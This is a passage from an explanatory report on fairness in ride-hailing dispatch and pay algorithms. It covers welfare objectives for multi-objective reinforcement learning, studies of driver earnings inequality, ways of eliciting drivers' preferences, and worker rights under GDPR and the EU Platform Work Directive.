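| Worst-off | (4.5, 4.5, 4.5) | (6, 4, 5) | (6, 4, 5) |
| Gini (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | (6, 4, 5) | (4.5, 4.5, 4.5) | (10, 2, 4) |

The Nash product is the only objective whose best policy doesn't depend on the units used to measure each party's welfare. Fan and colleagues demonstrated this with a simulated agent that gathered gold, gems and swords. An agent trained on a weighted sum tended to neglect swords, and when they raised the reward for swords to 50, it gathered swords and neglected gems. An agent trained on the Nash product kept roughly the same mix after the change.

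The Nash product still depends on the starting point from which gains are measured. Counting a driver's whole pay as gain overstates how well off the driver is and shifts the result toward the platform. If any party's gain is zero, the whole product is zero, whatever the others get. Fan and colleagues avoid this in their experiments by adding a small constant to each entry, which makes the product only approximately independent of units.

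Measuring each party's welfare in pounds lets us add it up, but it assumes that a pound matters as much to a company as to a driver who is short of rent.

### Why the algorithm needs a memory

The usual update rule adds the reward from a trip to the value of what comes afterwards. This works for a weighted sum because the designer can add up the weighted entries after each step and train on the total as a normal reward, as *AETDICE* (2026) explains. It fails for the other welfare functions because the welfare of a whole day does not equal the morning's welfare plus the afternoon's.

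A dispatch policy that maximizes the Nash product of drivers' earnings has to include what each driver has already earned in its state. Suppose two drivers are waiting on the same corner when a £30 trip comes up, and one has earned £100 that day and the other £20. Giving the trip to the first makes the product 130 × 20 = 2,600, while giving it to the second makes it 100 × 50 = 5,000, so the second should get it. If their earnings were swapped, the first should get it. A standard dispatch system represents both cases with the same place, time and request, so it can't distinguish them.

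Fan and colleagues use a small example to show how much worse an algorithm can do when it ignores past trips. In the example, adapted here to ten drivers, one driver chosen at random gets a trip. The algorithm then has nine identical trips to assign and must leave one driver out. If it keeps a record of the first trip, it leaves out the driver who got it, and everyone ends the day with one trip. If it uses only the current situation, it has a one in ten chance of leaving out the right driver. Otherwise, one driver ends the day with no trips and the Nash product is zero.

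### Fair on average or fair in fact

A weighted sum of the parties' welfare can rule out an even split, whatever the weights. Suppose two drivers share a small area, and the platform has three policies for the day, which pay the drivers £100 and £0, £0 and £100, or £40 each. If the weights sum to one, the even split scores £40. The larger weight is at least a half, so one of the lopsided policies always scores at least £50. *gTLO* (2022) explains that weighted sums find only policies on the convex parts of the Pareto frontier, where it bulges outward.

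Now suppose the platform tosses a coin each morning to choose between the two lopsided policies, so each driver can expect £50. If the designer calculates the expected totals and then applies the Nash function (here the square root of the product), the coin toss scores £50 and beats the policy that gives each driver £40. This method measures the welfare of expected totals. The designer could instead measure expected welfare by applying the function to each day's result and then averaging, but the coin toss would score zero because one driver always gets nothing. For a concave function such as Nash, expected welfare can never exceed the welfare of expected totals.

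Siddique and colleagues maximize a measure of welfare calculated from the parties' expected total rewards. They prove that a policy that ignores past earnings can achieve the maximum, though it may have to choose some actions at random. But with discounted rewards, the best policy can depend on the state in which the day starts, so a plan that was best in the morning may no longer look best at noon. They show that this inconsistency disappears when the objective uses long-run average rewards instead.

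Fan and colleagues maximize expected welfare so that a policy that is unfair every day does not count as fair. This objective is much harder to optimize. They prove that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can always get arbitrarily close to the best expected Nash welfare, even when nothing is random and the problem is small enough to write out in a table.

The length of the accounting period can matter more than the choice between the two goals. Over 20 working days, a fairly typical result of the coin tosses would be 12 good days for one driver and 8 for the other. They would earn £1,200 and £800, for a Nash score of about £980, compared with £800 from the steady £40 a day. A policy that used the previous day's result could do even better by alternating the good days, which would give each driver £1,000. But a month is too long to wait for a driver whose rent is due on Friday.

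### Welfare Q-Learning, step by step

Fan and colleagues' algorithm, Welfare Q-Learning, keeps a table with a vector *Q*(*s*, *a*) for each state *s* and action *a*. The vector estimates how much each party will receive in future if the algorithm takes that action. Training repeats five steps:

1. At the start of the day, set every party's running total to zero.
2. For each available action, add its vector of estimated future gains to the running totals and calculate the welfare of the result. Usually take the action with the highest score, but occasionally take a random one in order to explore.
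3. Observe the reward vector *r* and the new state *s′*.
4. Find the action *a\** in the new state whose own vector has the highest welfare, and move the old estimate toward what this implies:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma\, Q(s',a^{*}) - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

5. Add *r* to the running totals and return to step 2.

In steps 2 and 5, the algorithm also discounts later gains so that past and future amounts are comparable.

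Suppose two drivers have earned £100 and £20 so far. One action would bring them an estimated £40 and £10 over the rest of the day, and another would bring them £10 and £30. If only future earnings count, the first action has the higher Nash product (40 × 10 = 400, against 10 × 30 = 300). If past earnings are included, the second has the higher product (110 × 50 = 5,500, against 140 × 30 = 4,200).

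The running totals affect which action the algorithm takes in step 2 but not the estimates it learns in step 4, so the table doesn't need a separate entry for every possible history of earnings. The estimates are therefore calculated as if the algorithm will ignore past earnings when it chooses future actions, and Fan and colleagues interpret them as a lower bound on what it can achieve. They prove that the estimates converge, but not that the resulting policy is the best one.

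In a test with a simulated taxi that earned a separate reward for each of several routes, Welfare Q-Learning had the highest Nash score and the second-highest total reward. The best weighted sum of the rewards had the highest total and the lowest Nash score, because no set of weights led the taxi to serve every route. Switching between routes every 227 steps did nearly as well as Welfare Q-Learning, but the researchers had to search for that interval.

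Learning slowed as the number of routes grew, since each entry in the table needs one number per party. With 10,000 drivers, the table would need 10,000 numbers for every combination of state and action. Neural networks can replace the table, and Siddique and colleagues adapted three standard deep learning methods to the generalized Gini function. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites later uses of that function in traffic control and in teams of cooperating agents. *AETDICE* covers both kinds of welfare goal in one framework and learns from recorded data, so training would not require experimenting on drivers.

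### A month of trips at an Asian taxi company

The first detailed study of fairness over time in ride-hailing, *Two-Sided Fairness for Repeated Matchings in Two-Sided Markets* (Sühr, Biega and colleagues, 2019), used no reinforcement learning. It drew on a month of 2016 records from a taxi app in a major Asian city, covering 1,462 drivers and 231,268 jobs. The company sent each customer the nearest free taxi. By the end of the month, the lower-earning half of the drivers had received 28% of the income, and the bottom tenth had made almost nothing. The researchers found no link between a driver's location and the supply of jobs, so drivers could do little to change this.

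Their idea was that no single match has to be fair if earnings even out over weeks. They measured a driver's gain from a job as the length of the trip minus the distance to the pickup, and a passenger's loss as that same pickup distance. They then replayed the month under different rules:

| Change from sending the nearest taxi | Drivers' total gain | Total pickup distance | Inequality in total gains | Inequality in gains per active hour |
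|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-off driver chooses first | −41.2% | +190.1% | −99.6% | −21.3% |
| Optimize equality of drivers' totals | +0.3% | −1.3% | −13.1% | −6.6% |
| Optimize equality of drivers' hourly gains | −2.7% | +12.8% | +135.4% | +444.1% |
| Optimize hourly equality for drivers and equality for passengers | +1.0% | −4.4% | −3.1% | −0.8% |

Letting the worst-off driver choose first removed nearly all the inequality in total gains, but it sent drivers across the city for jobs that someone else could have reached in minutes. The median driver's gain fell by 38%. Drivers who worked long hours also did worse per hour, since every extra job moved them down the queue.

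The third rule went wrong because it measured equality by comparing each driver with the best hourly average anyone had reached. When a driver with a very high average logged off, that average remained the target, out of reach for everyone else. One job raises a newcomer's average much more than a veteran's, so the algorithm kept choosing newcomers, and the drivers who had worked the longest ended up earning almost nothing per hour. Sühr and colleagues suggest comparing drivers only with others who are free at the time.

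The last rule did not reduce efficiency, but it also barely reduced inequality. In this study, reducing inequality substantially required a large loss of efficiency. The small gains in efficiency may not carry over to other cities, because the researchers attribute some of them to where drivers happened to end up in these data.

### Learning to share out trips

A dispatch algorithm that looks ahead might do better, since it can help a low earner by placing that driver well for the next trip instead of sending them on a long pickup now. *Learning to Assign* (Shi, Tong and colleagues, 2021) presents such an algorithm, called LAF. Much like the systems at DiDi and Lyft, LAF weights possible matches using learned values of locations, but it also checks drivers' earnings rates to keep those rates close together.

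LAF measures a driver's earnings against the median for that hour of the day. A night driver who makes £12 when the median is £12 therefore counts as doing as well as a daytime driver who makes £20 when the median is £20. This avoids penalizing drivers for working at busy times, but it also treats low night-time pay as fair. Compared with two earlier fairness methods, LAF improved fairness by 45.7% to 86.7% and drivers' total earnings by 7.7% to 29.1%. These comparisons show the benefit of looking ahead, but not how much in earnings LAF gives up for fairness relative to an algorithm that only maximizes earnings.

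Sun, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Optimizing Long-Term Efficiency and Fairness in Ride-Hailing*, add repositioning of idle drivers. They train each driver's policy on the objective

$$\max_{\pi}\ \Big[(1-\lambda)\,\min_i J_i(\pi) \;+\; \lambda \sum_j J_j(\pi)\Big]$$

where *J* is a driver's expected income by the end of the period and λ sets the balance between the lowest earner and the total. Take the earlier example in which two drivers earn either £100 each or £170 and £40. The equal split scores higher for any λ below about 0.86, although its total is £10 lower.

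Training alternates between finding the driver with the lowest expected income and changing the policies to raise both that income and the total. Fairness over time depends on past earnings, so each driver's inputs include their own earnings so far and the average and lowest earnings of drivers nearby. Sun and colleagues tested the method on more than 2 million orders from Haikou, 5 million from Chengdu and 6 million from New York. They report that it beat existing methods on both total income and the lowest income in all three cities.

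*HCRide*, the 2025 dispatch system, is designed to even out passengers' waiting times rather than drivers' incomes. Its reward falls as passengers wait longer and as their waits differ more from a benchmark for their area. A constraint limits how often drivers are sent to areas they usually avoid. The tests used 1.07 million orders from Shenzhen and 214,000 from New York. Compared with a rule that minimizes waits at each moment, *HCRide* cut average waits by 5.5% in Shenzhen and 7.2% in New York, and cut the unevenness of waits between areas by 13% and 15%. In Shenzhen, the share of orders that took drivers to areas they avoid fell from 18.2% to about 14.7%.

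*HCRide* found no trade-off between efficiency and fairness either, but its definition of fairness favors the platform. An area's benchmark wait rises with the number of passengers per driver who likes to work there, so residents of a neighborhood that drivers avoid have a longer "fair" wait. Neither the reward nor the constraint includes driver pay.

### When a fairness penalty hurts everyone

*Long-term Fairness in Ride-Hailing Platform* (Kang, Chan and colleagues, 2024) added a forecast of future requests so that the algorithm could make up for a driver's bad day later in the week. Its objective is drivers' total gain minus a penalty for variance between drivers. On 2016 Manhattan taxi records, the method achieved a total gain of 95,824, about 12% more than the best competing fair method, with a smaller spread between drivers.

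Without the fairness penalty, the same method achieved a total of 2,194,901, nearly 23 times as much. The reported averages imply 20 simulated drivers, so the penalty reduced the average driver's gain from about 110,000 to 4,800. Income was much more uneven without the penalty, but a driver one standard deviation below the average would still have had about 58,000. If the published figures are correct, the penalty reduced the total by 96% and probably left nearly every driver worse off.

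A variance penalty can favour a policy that makes every driver poorer, because variance grows with the square of the amounts. Suppose one policy pays two drivers £100 and £140 and another pays them £50 each. If the score is total pay minus variance, the first policy scores 240 − 400 = −160 and the second scores 100 − 0 = 100, so the algorithm would choose the second. If the designer recorded pay in hundreds of pounds, the scores would be 2.36 and 1, and the algorithm would choose the first. Kang and colleagues scale the penalty down to limit this problem, but they then have to tune the scaling factor.

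As long as all gains are positive, the sum, the Nash product and the generalized Gini function never give a higher score to an outcome that is worse for everyone. That is a strong reason to use one of them instead of subtracting a penalty for inequality.

### Equal pay from the same starting point

Fair dispatch tries to equalize drivers' income by changing who gets which trip. *Dynamic Car Dispatching and Pricing* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) changes their pay instead. Its algorithm first sets fares and plans routes to maximize total fares minus the cost of driving. It then divides the money so that drivers who start from the same place at the same time can expect the same net income.

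To do this, it gives each place and time a value *P*, which is the net income a driver there can still expect. The pay for going from *s* to *s′* is the cost *c* of driving there plus the fall in that value:

$$y(s,s') = c(s,s') + P(s) - P(s')$$

Suppose two drivers are in a place worth £30, meaning that a driver there can expect to make £30 after costs. One takes a trip that costs £4 and ends somewhere worth £22, so the pay is £12. The other takes a trip that costs £3 and ends somewhere worth £10, so the pay is £23. After costs, the first driver makes £8 and can expect another £22, while the second makes £20 and can expect another £10. Both can expect £30 in total, so neither has a reason to refuse the trip or envy the other.

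The researchers tested the algorithm on DiDi records from Chengdu, with 13,411 drivers working between 8 am and 1 pm. Total fares minus driving costs were 23% higher than when fares depended only on distance. Before the second phase, drivers who started at the same place and time typically differed in net income by about 17% of the average. The second phase eliminated these differences without reducing efficiency, because it moved money between drivers and left every fare and trip unchanged.

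Drivers who start in different places can still earn very different amounts. The results assume that drivers follow the planned routes. The objective also leaves out riders' surplus. Everyone pays the same fare for the same trip at the same time, but the algorithm sets that fare to maximize revenue.

### Perfect equality at low pay

These systems measure how drivers do compared with one another. The inequality measure that Sühr and colleagues use depends only on the ratio of each driver's earnings to the average. If three drivers earn £100, £120 and £140, and the platform then raises its take rate until they earn £50, £60 and £70, measured inequality doesn't change. If the platform paid all three £50, they would be perfectly equal by this measure.

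Kang and colleagues acknowledge that, at the extreme, "no earnings for everyone is absolutely fair". One of the simple algorithms they tested produced a similar result. All 20 drivers made large losses, between 75,654 and 75,804, which was the smallest relative spread of any method compared.

Adding total income to the objective rules out such absurd results, but it doesn't bring in the platform's share, because of what the studies count as income:

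| Study | What counts as a driver's gain |
|---|---|
| Sühr and colleagues | Trip distance minus pickup distance |
| Shi and colleagues | The full price of the trip |
| Sun and colleagues | The full price of the trip |
| Zhao and colleagues | A share of all fares, minus driving costs |
| Kang and colleagues | Trip distance minus pickup distance |

In *Fair and Efficient Ridesharing*, Makhdomi and Gillani (2024) simulate sending low-earning drivers to busier areas in Washington and New York. They likewise count fares minus fuel costs, without deducting a commission. Sun and colleagues define the platform's efficiency as the sum of all drivers' incomes, so the same number represents the interests of both the platform and the drivers. Zhao and colleagues leave out the platform's profit and say in a footnote that it would be easy to add.

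An algorithm of this kind could therefore work perfectly while a platform's take rate rose from 25% to 50%. In the UK trip records, most drivers who worked throughout the change to dynamic pricing ended up earning less per hour. If they had all lost the same percentage, a measure of inequality between them would not have changed.

The researchers can reasonably reply that a dispatch algorithm normally doesn't set pay, so it can only divide the money that drivers receive as a group, and that dividing it badly does real harm. In the Asian taxi data, the bottom tenth of drivers had almost no income, so they would have gained far more from a fair share of the trips than from a slightly lower commission. A city could also fix drivers' total pay with a pay floor or a cap on the take rate and let fair dispatch divide it.

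That reply works if the total paid to drivers doesn't depend on how the platform divides it, but it may. Suppose two drivers will each quit if they earn less than £90 a day. If dispatch gives one of them 40% of the pay and the other 60%, the platform must pay £225 a day to keep both. With equal shares, £180 is enough. Fair dispatch saves the platform £45 a day, and the algorithm doesn't require it to share any of that with drivers. Sühr and colleagues and Sun and colleagues both present fairness partly as a way to keep drivers on the platform, which gives companies a reason to adopt it but not to pass on the savings.

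### Giving the platform an entry too

A fuller answer is to include the platform, drivers and riders in one vector and let the algorithm choose fares and pay as well as matches. The example market from the pricing section shows what this would do. Considering only fares and pay at which riders request as many trips as drivers will serve, the objectives lead to these results:

| Objective | Fare | Pay | Trips per hour | Platform income | Driver surplus | Rider surplus |
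|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform income | £35.00 | £12.50 | 30 | £675 | £112.50 | £225 |
| Sum | £20.00 | £20.00 | 60 | £0 | £450 | £900 |
| Nash product | £25.00 | £17.50 | 50 | £375 | £312.50 | £625 |
| Worst-off | £24.29 | £17.86 | 51 | £331 | £331 | £661 |

Maximizing the sum of the parties' welfare leaves the platform with nothing, because any margin prevents some worthwhile trips. In practice, the platform couldn't cover its other costs. Maximizing the Nash product happens to give the same fare and pay as the rule that guaranteed drivers 70% of the fare. A higher take rate would immediately affect both the Nash product and the worst-off rule, because it would reduce the drivers' welfare.

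When the vector includes the platform as well as drivers, someone has to decide how much the platform's gains should count, and the mathematics doesn't determine who. Siddique and colleagues require a fair solution to treat identical users alike, which makes sense for two drivers on the same corner. But a company differs from a driver, and it isn't obvious that a 10% gain for its shareholders should count as much as a 10% gain for everyone who drives for it. Giving each driver a separate entry would shift the balance toward drivers, because 1,000 driver entries would outweigh a single entry for the platform. A city could also leave the platform out of the welfare function and add a constraint that it must cover its costs.

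The algorithm would also need estimates of drivers' and riders' surplus, which platforms can get from the acceptance curves described earlier. Nouli and colleagues used such curves to avoid paying workers more than necessary, but an algorithm could also use them to raise the offer when a driver would gain little from a trip.

Cost is the larger obstacle. In the example market, the platform would lose £300 an hour, or 44% of its income, if it maximized the Nash product instead of its own income. Sharing trips more evenly among drivers cost little or nothing in most of the dispatch simulations, so a company is much more likely to adopt that voluntarily.

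## How drivers, riders and others can be given a say

Companies that give up income for the sake of drivers and riders usually do so because someone can press them to. How much influence people have depends on what the platform measures, whose preferences set the weights or limits, who can check the result, and who can change the algorithm. European law gives drivers fairly strong rights to information about the algorithms that manage them, weaker rights to be consulted, and no right to choose the objective. Residents and taxi drivers, who have no account with the platform, have almost no say.

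### What a driver's yes is worth as evidence

Platforms already learn about people's preferences by watching what they do. When a platform uses an acceptance curve, it assumes that a driver who takes a trip for £11 is better off with the trip than without it. This evidence is easy to collect and covers every driver. It can also reveal problems that nobody has reported. In simulations, Nouli and colleagues noticed that strong preferences about location could leave some areas underserved, which a platform could address by paying more for trips there.

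But acceptance only shows that an offer beats the driver's alternatives at that moment. Suppose a one-hour trip leaves a driver with £10 after fuel and wear. A driver who can earn £12 an hour in a warehouse refuses the trip, but accepts it if the warehouse closes. An algorithm that treated acceptance as a measure of welfare would count the closure as an improvement.

Staying on the platform is no better as evidence of satisfaction, because measuring satisfaction by retention means counting workers as satisfied for as long as they keep delivering, whatever their conditions. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) cites a survey of about 1,000 delivery workers in Paris and Bordeaux who earned less than €4 an hour after expenses, about a third of the French minimum wage. More than half had gone a whole day in the past year without a proper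 meal because they couldn't afford one.

Drivers may also accept bad trips because they fear the consequences of refusing. Suppose a trip pays £8 but the driver needs £10 to make it worthwhile. If the driver expects a refusal to cost £5 in lost offers later, they will accept and lose £2 instead. The platform then records that the driver will work for £8 and may offer £8 again. This happens even if the platform doesn't punish refusals, as long as the driver believes it does.

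Many drivers do hold that belief. *Rideshare Transparency* (2024), a study of what American drivers want to know about the apps, drew on interviews and Reddit discussions, including 7,221 items about how the apps allocate trips. Drivers in the study thought their acceptance and cancellation rates affected the quality of the trips they were offered, but they couldn't prove it. Simet and Bacciarelli of Human Rights Watch report that drivers in the organization's research across a dozen countries had accepted rides they considered unsafe because refusing might lower their ratings and put their accounts at risk. Uber, as noted earlier, denies that refusals affect pay. But according to Simet and Bacciarelli, a court in Bologna ruled in 2020 that another app, Deliveroo, had unlawfully reduced couriers' access to shifts after they missed work, even if they had been ill or on strike.

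A platform could measure how often drivers accept trips because they fear that refusing will hurt their later offers. It could promise a random half of its drivers that refusals would have no effect on later offers, then compare the two halves' acceptance rates. If 80% of drivers accepted an £8 trip without the promise and 60% accepted it with the promise, fear would account for a quarter of the first group's acceptances. The estimate would be too low if drivers didn't believe the promise.

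### Models that vote

An alternative is to ask people what they want and build their answers into the allocation algorithm. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) made the best-known attempt in *WeBuildAI*, working with a nonprofit that collects donated food and takes it to organizations that need it. Always sending donations to the nearest organization is most efficient, but it can leave out poorer places farther away.

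In this method, each participant first builds a model of their own views, either by choosing between pairs of possible recipients until an algorithm can predict their choices, or by writing down a scoring rule. When a donation arrives, every participant's model ranks the possible recipients. The system then combines the rankings with the Borda rule, which *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) describes as a positional voting method. With three options, a first place earns two points, a second place one and a last place none, and the option with the most points wins.

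The participants were confident that their models represented their beliefs. According to *WeBuildAI*, their participation made the process fairer, improved how the algorithm distributed donations and taught them more about algorithms. It also revealed inconsistencies in how the nonprofit's staff had been making decisions.

These results are encouraging, but the setting was unusually favourable because the donors, volunteers, recipients and staff all wanted the food to reach people who needed it, and nobody's profit depended on the outcome. On a ride-hailing platform, an extra pound for the driver has to come from the rider or the company.

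The researchers also had to decide how many votes each group should have, so they asked the participants, who on average gave the most influence to the service's own staff. A platform would face a harder version of this choice. If each driver's model had one vote, people who drive for two hours a month might outvote those who depend on the work. If votes were proportional to hours, the reverse could happen. If riders had one vote each, they would outnumber drivers many times over.

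### When drivers want different things

Drivers don't all want the same algorithm. In *Rideshare Transparency*, long-standing drivers complained that the app seemed to favor newcomers. If they are right, removing the advantage would help them and hurt the newcomers.

A group of 100 drivers might have to choose among three rules for assigning trips. The first gives priority to drivers on long shifts, the second evens out earnings, and the third sends the nearest driver.

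| Drivers | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 full-timers | Long shifts | Equal earnings | Nearest |
| 35 part-timers | Equal earnings | Long shifts | Nearest |
| 20 occasional drivers | Nearest | Equal earnings | Long shifts |

If only first choices counted, the long-shift rule would win with 45 votes. Under the Borda rule, equal earnings wins with 135 points, against 125 for long shifts and 40 for nearest. Equal earnings seems a reasonable compromise, since nobody ranks it last. Training a single model on everyone's answers might have hidden the disagreement that separate models keep visible.

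### Why people might not answer honestly

The 45 full-timers can get their way by lying. If they pretend to like equal earnings least, it loses 45 points and the long-shift rule wins. The part-timers may see this coming and do the same to the long-shift rule:

| | Long shifts | Equal earnings | Nearest | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | 125 | 135 | 40 | Equal earnings |
| Full-timers lie | 125 | 90 | 85 | Long shifts |
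| Full-timers and part-timers lie | 90 | 90 | 120 | Nearest |

In the last row, the winner is the rule that 80 of the 100 drivers like least. Changing the voting method would not remove the problem, because Gibbard and Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that if at least three outcomes can win, any method that doesn't leave the decision to chance or to one person can reward a dishonest vote.

Money makes it easier to get honest reports from users. In *Strategyproof Deep Reinforcement Learning for Online Resource Allocation*, Dehghan, Stein and colleagues (2026) study a system that allocates a scarce resource, such as places at a charging station for electric cars. Each user reports how much a task is worth to them, how long it will take and how much capacity it needs. The system must accept or reject the task immediately, without knowing who will arrive later. A system is strategyproof if nobody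 can do better by misreporting, whatever the others report.

Two features together make the system strategyproof. First, the learned rule is monotone, meaning that reporting a higher value never lowers a user's chance of acceptance, and reporting a longer task or a larger need never raises it. Second, an accepted user pays the lowest value the rule would have accepted, rather than the value they reported.

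Suppose the rule would accept any report of at least £8 for a particular charging slot. A user who values the slot at £10 and reports that honestly pays £8 and gains £2. Reporting £15 would change nothing, and reporting £7 would lose the slot. A user who values it at £6 could get the slot by reporting £9, but would pay £8 and lose £2. Understating the length of the task doesn't help either, because the user would pay for a slot too short to finish in.

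Neural networks don't normally guarantee that a higher report can't hurt, so Dehghan and colleagues use one built to keep that guarantee after every training update. The network can still learn complicated rules about timing. For example, if a valuable task needs two resources and one is busy, the other can go to a less valuable task in the meantime.

The system was trained to maximize the total value of completed tasks to users, rather than revenue. In a test designed to include two conflicting patterns of this kind, it achieved 97.8% of an upper bound calculated with all arrivals known. A simpler strategyproof learner achieved 93.8%, and serving tasks in order of arrival achieved 89.0%. A version trained to imitate another decision rule reached 97.5% in 261 seconds, about 89 times faster than reinforcement learning.

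The same idea could work in reverse for drivers' pay. Suppose a platform asks drivers the least they would accept for a trip, and one driver is the best choice at any price up to £14. If the platform pays that driver £14 even if they ask for less, a driver who needs £11 has no reason to claim £13. By contrast, the pay policy of Nouli and colleagues offers less to a driver who seems willing to work for less, so an honest driver loses money. To get honest answers, the platform has to pay the driver in this example £3 more than they need.

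The guarantee covers only the current decision under a fixed rule, so it could fail if the platform retrained the rule on drivers' past answers. The method also depends on payments, so it can't repair a vote on how to assign trips.

### Consultation without control

Even honest, accurately counted answers have no effect unless somebody is required to act on them. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* describes AI systems built from parts supplied by many contributors. But the researchers assembled and ran the systems themselves, and they call the result a technical basis on which collective governance could be built, not an example of it.

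The party that runs a consultation usually chooses its subject. In the example with 100 drivers, all three options concern how to share out trips. A platform could hold the vote, adopt the winning option, and raise its take rate the following month without breaking any promise. Drivers would have real influence over dispatch but none over pay, which probably matters more to most of them.

Repeated requests for opinions can also backfire. *The Right to AI* (2025), a paper that argues for public control over AI systems, warns that people tire of taking part when nothing tangible follows. The drivers who still respond may be the angriest or the ones with the most free time, so their answers would be a poor guide to what the rest want.

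Drivers have some control if a rule they vote for stays in place until both sides agree to change it, even when the company objects because the rule costs it, say, 5% of its income. If the platform can ignore the vote, it has only consulted them.

### Unions, cooperatives and data organizations

Collective bargaining can give drivers that kind of control, since a signed agreement binds the company. In December 2021, Just Eat's delivery company in Spain signed an agreement with the unions CCOO and UGT that covers algorithms as well as pay and hours. The agreement gave workers' representatives a right to information about the parameters that affect working conditions and created a joint committee on the algorithm, but it did not give the representatives a veto over the algorithm's design.

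A union doesn't need to understand the code to bargain over results. It could negotiate a minimum of £17 per logged-in hour and leave the company to find the policy that meets it most cheaply, as in a constrained Markov decision process. The union would still need data to check that drivers were getting the minimum. Just Eat's Spanish couriers also had the advantage of being employees. Most ride-hailing drivers are not, and competition law has traditionally treated self-employed people who agree on prices as a cartel.

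Drivers who own the platform can choose its objective directly. The Drivers Cooperative, which is owned by its drivers, launched a ride-hailing app in New York City in 2021. It still operates but is far smaller than Uber or Lyft, and much of its work has come from contracts, such as taking people to medical appointments.

A small cooperative struggles partly because it has fewer idle drivers near each rider, so pickups take longer. Riders then choose the faster app, and drivers can earn less per hour even if the cooperative pays them a larger share of each fare. Contracted trips avoid some of this problem because people book them in advance. Ownership also doesn't settle disagreements between drivers, who would still have to choose between rules like the three above.

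Worker data organizations help with checking. Worker Info Exchange supplied the records for the Oxford audit, and PersonalData.IO, an association in Geneva, does similar work. Swissinfo reports that Brahim Ben Ali, the French former driver mentioned earlier, asked Uber for all the data it held about him, and that Uber refused or gave only partial answers. After he helped organize protests in 2019, he lost access to the app without an explanation. He took his case to the French data protection authority, and his union worked with PersonalData.IO to reconstruct how Uber's system worked.

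Complaints by French drivers led to a large fine for Uber. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* reports that 171 drivers complained through a human rights group, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme. The Dutch authority handled the case because Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands. It found that between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software automatically suspended drivers over suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently removed some whose ratings stayed low. Uber has stopped the practice and appealed the fine, and the courts have not yet made a final decision.

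Independent researchers can also check a platform without its help. *Evaluating Fairness in Black-box Algorithmic Markets* (2024) used public datasets to audit ride-hailing in Chicago from both drivers' and riders' perspectives. It compared drivers' pay by age, race, education and time on the platform, found disparities, and concluded that they call for policy intervention. But a disparity in pay could come from the algorithm, the hours and areas drivers choose, or both. The audit ended with a request for better access to data, which only the companies or a government could grant.

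### What data protection law gives drivers

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies directly in every member state. Article 15 gives people the right of access that the Oxford audit relied on, and Article 20 lets them take some of their data elsewhere in a form that software can read. Article 22 restricts decisions made entirely by software that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. A company may still make such decisions if, for example, they are necessary for a contract, but the person can then demand human involvement, give their own view and contest the result.

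These rights work best for a single decision with an obvious effect, such as closing an account. They are harder to apply to pay, because one offer that is 40p too low hardly seems serious, even though thousands of them together are. The collective action in Amsterdam will test whether Article 22 covers pay set this way. The rights also belong to individuals, so a driver can contest an offer and even win a correction, but this gives nobody a say in what the algorithm maximizes.

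### The EU Platform Work Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, covers algorithms that manage workers. Its definition of an automated decision explicitly includes the pricing of individual assignments. It also helps workers establish that they are employees. If the facts indicate that the platform directs and controls them, the law presumes employment unless the platform proves otherwise.

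Article 9 requires platforms to explain the main parameters of their systems and how important each one is, including how a worker's own behavior influences decisions. Drivers in *Rideshare Transparency* could not settle whether refusing trips leads to fewer offers. Article 9 should answer that question, because a platform has to disclose such an effect if it exists.

The article does not explicitly require platforms to disclose the objective. A platform could list distance, demand and acceptance history as the main parameters of its pay system, in order of importance, without mentioning that it trained the system to maximize profit. A court might decide that the weights in the reward function also count as "main parameters", but the text is ambiguous.

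Article 7 bans platforms from processing data on workers' emotional state or private conversations, collecting data while workers are neither working nor offering to work, or trying to predict whether they will join a union or strike. It doesn't ban platforms from using a driver's accepted and refused offers to learn how little that driver will work for.

The directive also requires platforms to evaluate every two years how automated decisions affect workers, and to involve workers' representatives in the evaluation. Platforms must consult the representatives before making decisions likely to introduce automated decision-making systems or substantially change them. The representatives can bring in an expert if they need one, and a platform with more than 250 workers in the country must pay the expert's reasonable costs.

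This arrangement is hard to apply to a learning algorithm. Uber retrains the value function for its dispatch system every week. If every update counted as a substantial change, consultation would be needed every week, but if none did, the system could change a great deal over time without any. Although the directive doesn't say so, a sensible reading would require consultation when a company changes the reward, the limits or the kinds of data it uses, and leave routine retraining to the two-yearly evaluation.

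Much also depends on whether drivers count as employees. Article 15 gives representatives of self-employed people only some of the rights, and only to protect personal data:

| Right | Employees' representatives | Representatives of the self-employed |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed information about the algorithms | Yes | Yes |
| Results of the two-yearly evaluation | Yes | Yes |
| Request a review of a decision | Yes | Yes |
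| Take part in the evaluation | Yes | No |
| Consultation on new systems and major changes | Yes | No |
| An expert at the platform's expense | Yes, above 250 workers | No |

Individual drivers keep several protections whatever their status. A human must make any decision to suspend them or close their account. Drivers can ask the platform to explain other automated decisions and to review them, and it must answer a review request within two weeks. These rights to an explanation and a review exclude some drivers who count as business users under another EU law. Platforms must also give workers a private way to contact each other, and may not monitor it.

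The directive could improve measurement too. Platforms must, on request, tell authorities and representatives the average income and weekly hours of people who regularly work through them. But that article doesn't specify whether hours include standby time. Leaving it out can nearly double apparent hourly pay, as the UK trip records show.

### How many countries have adopted it

Member states had until December 2, 2026 to write the directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so in time, according to Haász (2026), *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*, which draws on a survey by the news site EUobserver. About ten other countries had finished consultations or published plans. Malta and Cyprus already had laws on the employment status of platform workers, and Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had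 put parts of the directive into effect.

Simet and Bacciarelli wrote the day before the deadline that eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft, and that France's labor minister had admitted that France would be late. Germany's Bundesrat, which represents the state governments, had called on the federal government to present a bill and suggested requiring food delivery platforms to employ their couriers directly. In *Employees without Employers*, Bronowicka and Kocher (2026) support this requirement because German platforms often use subcontractors.

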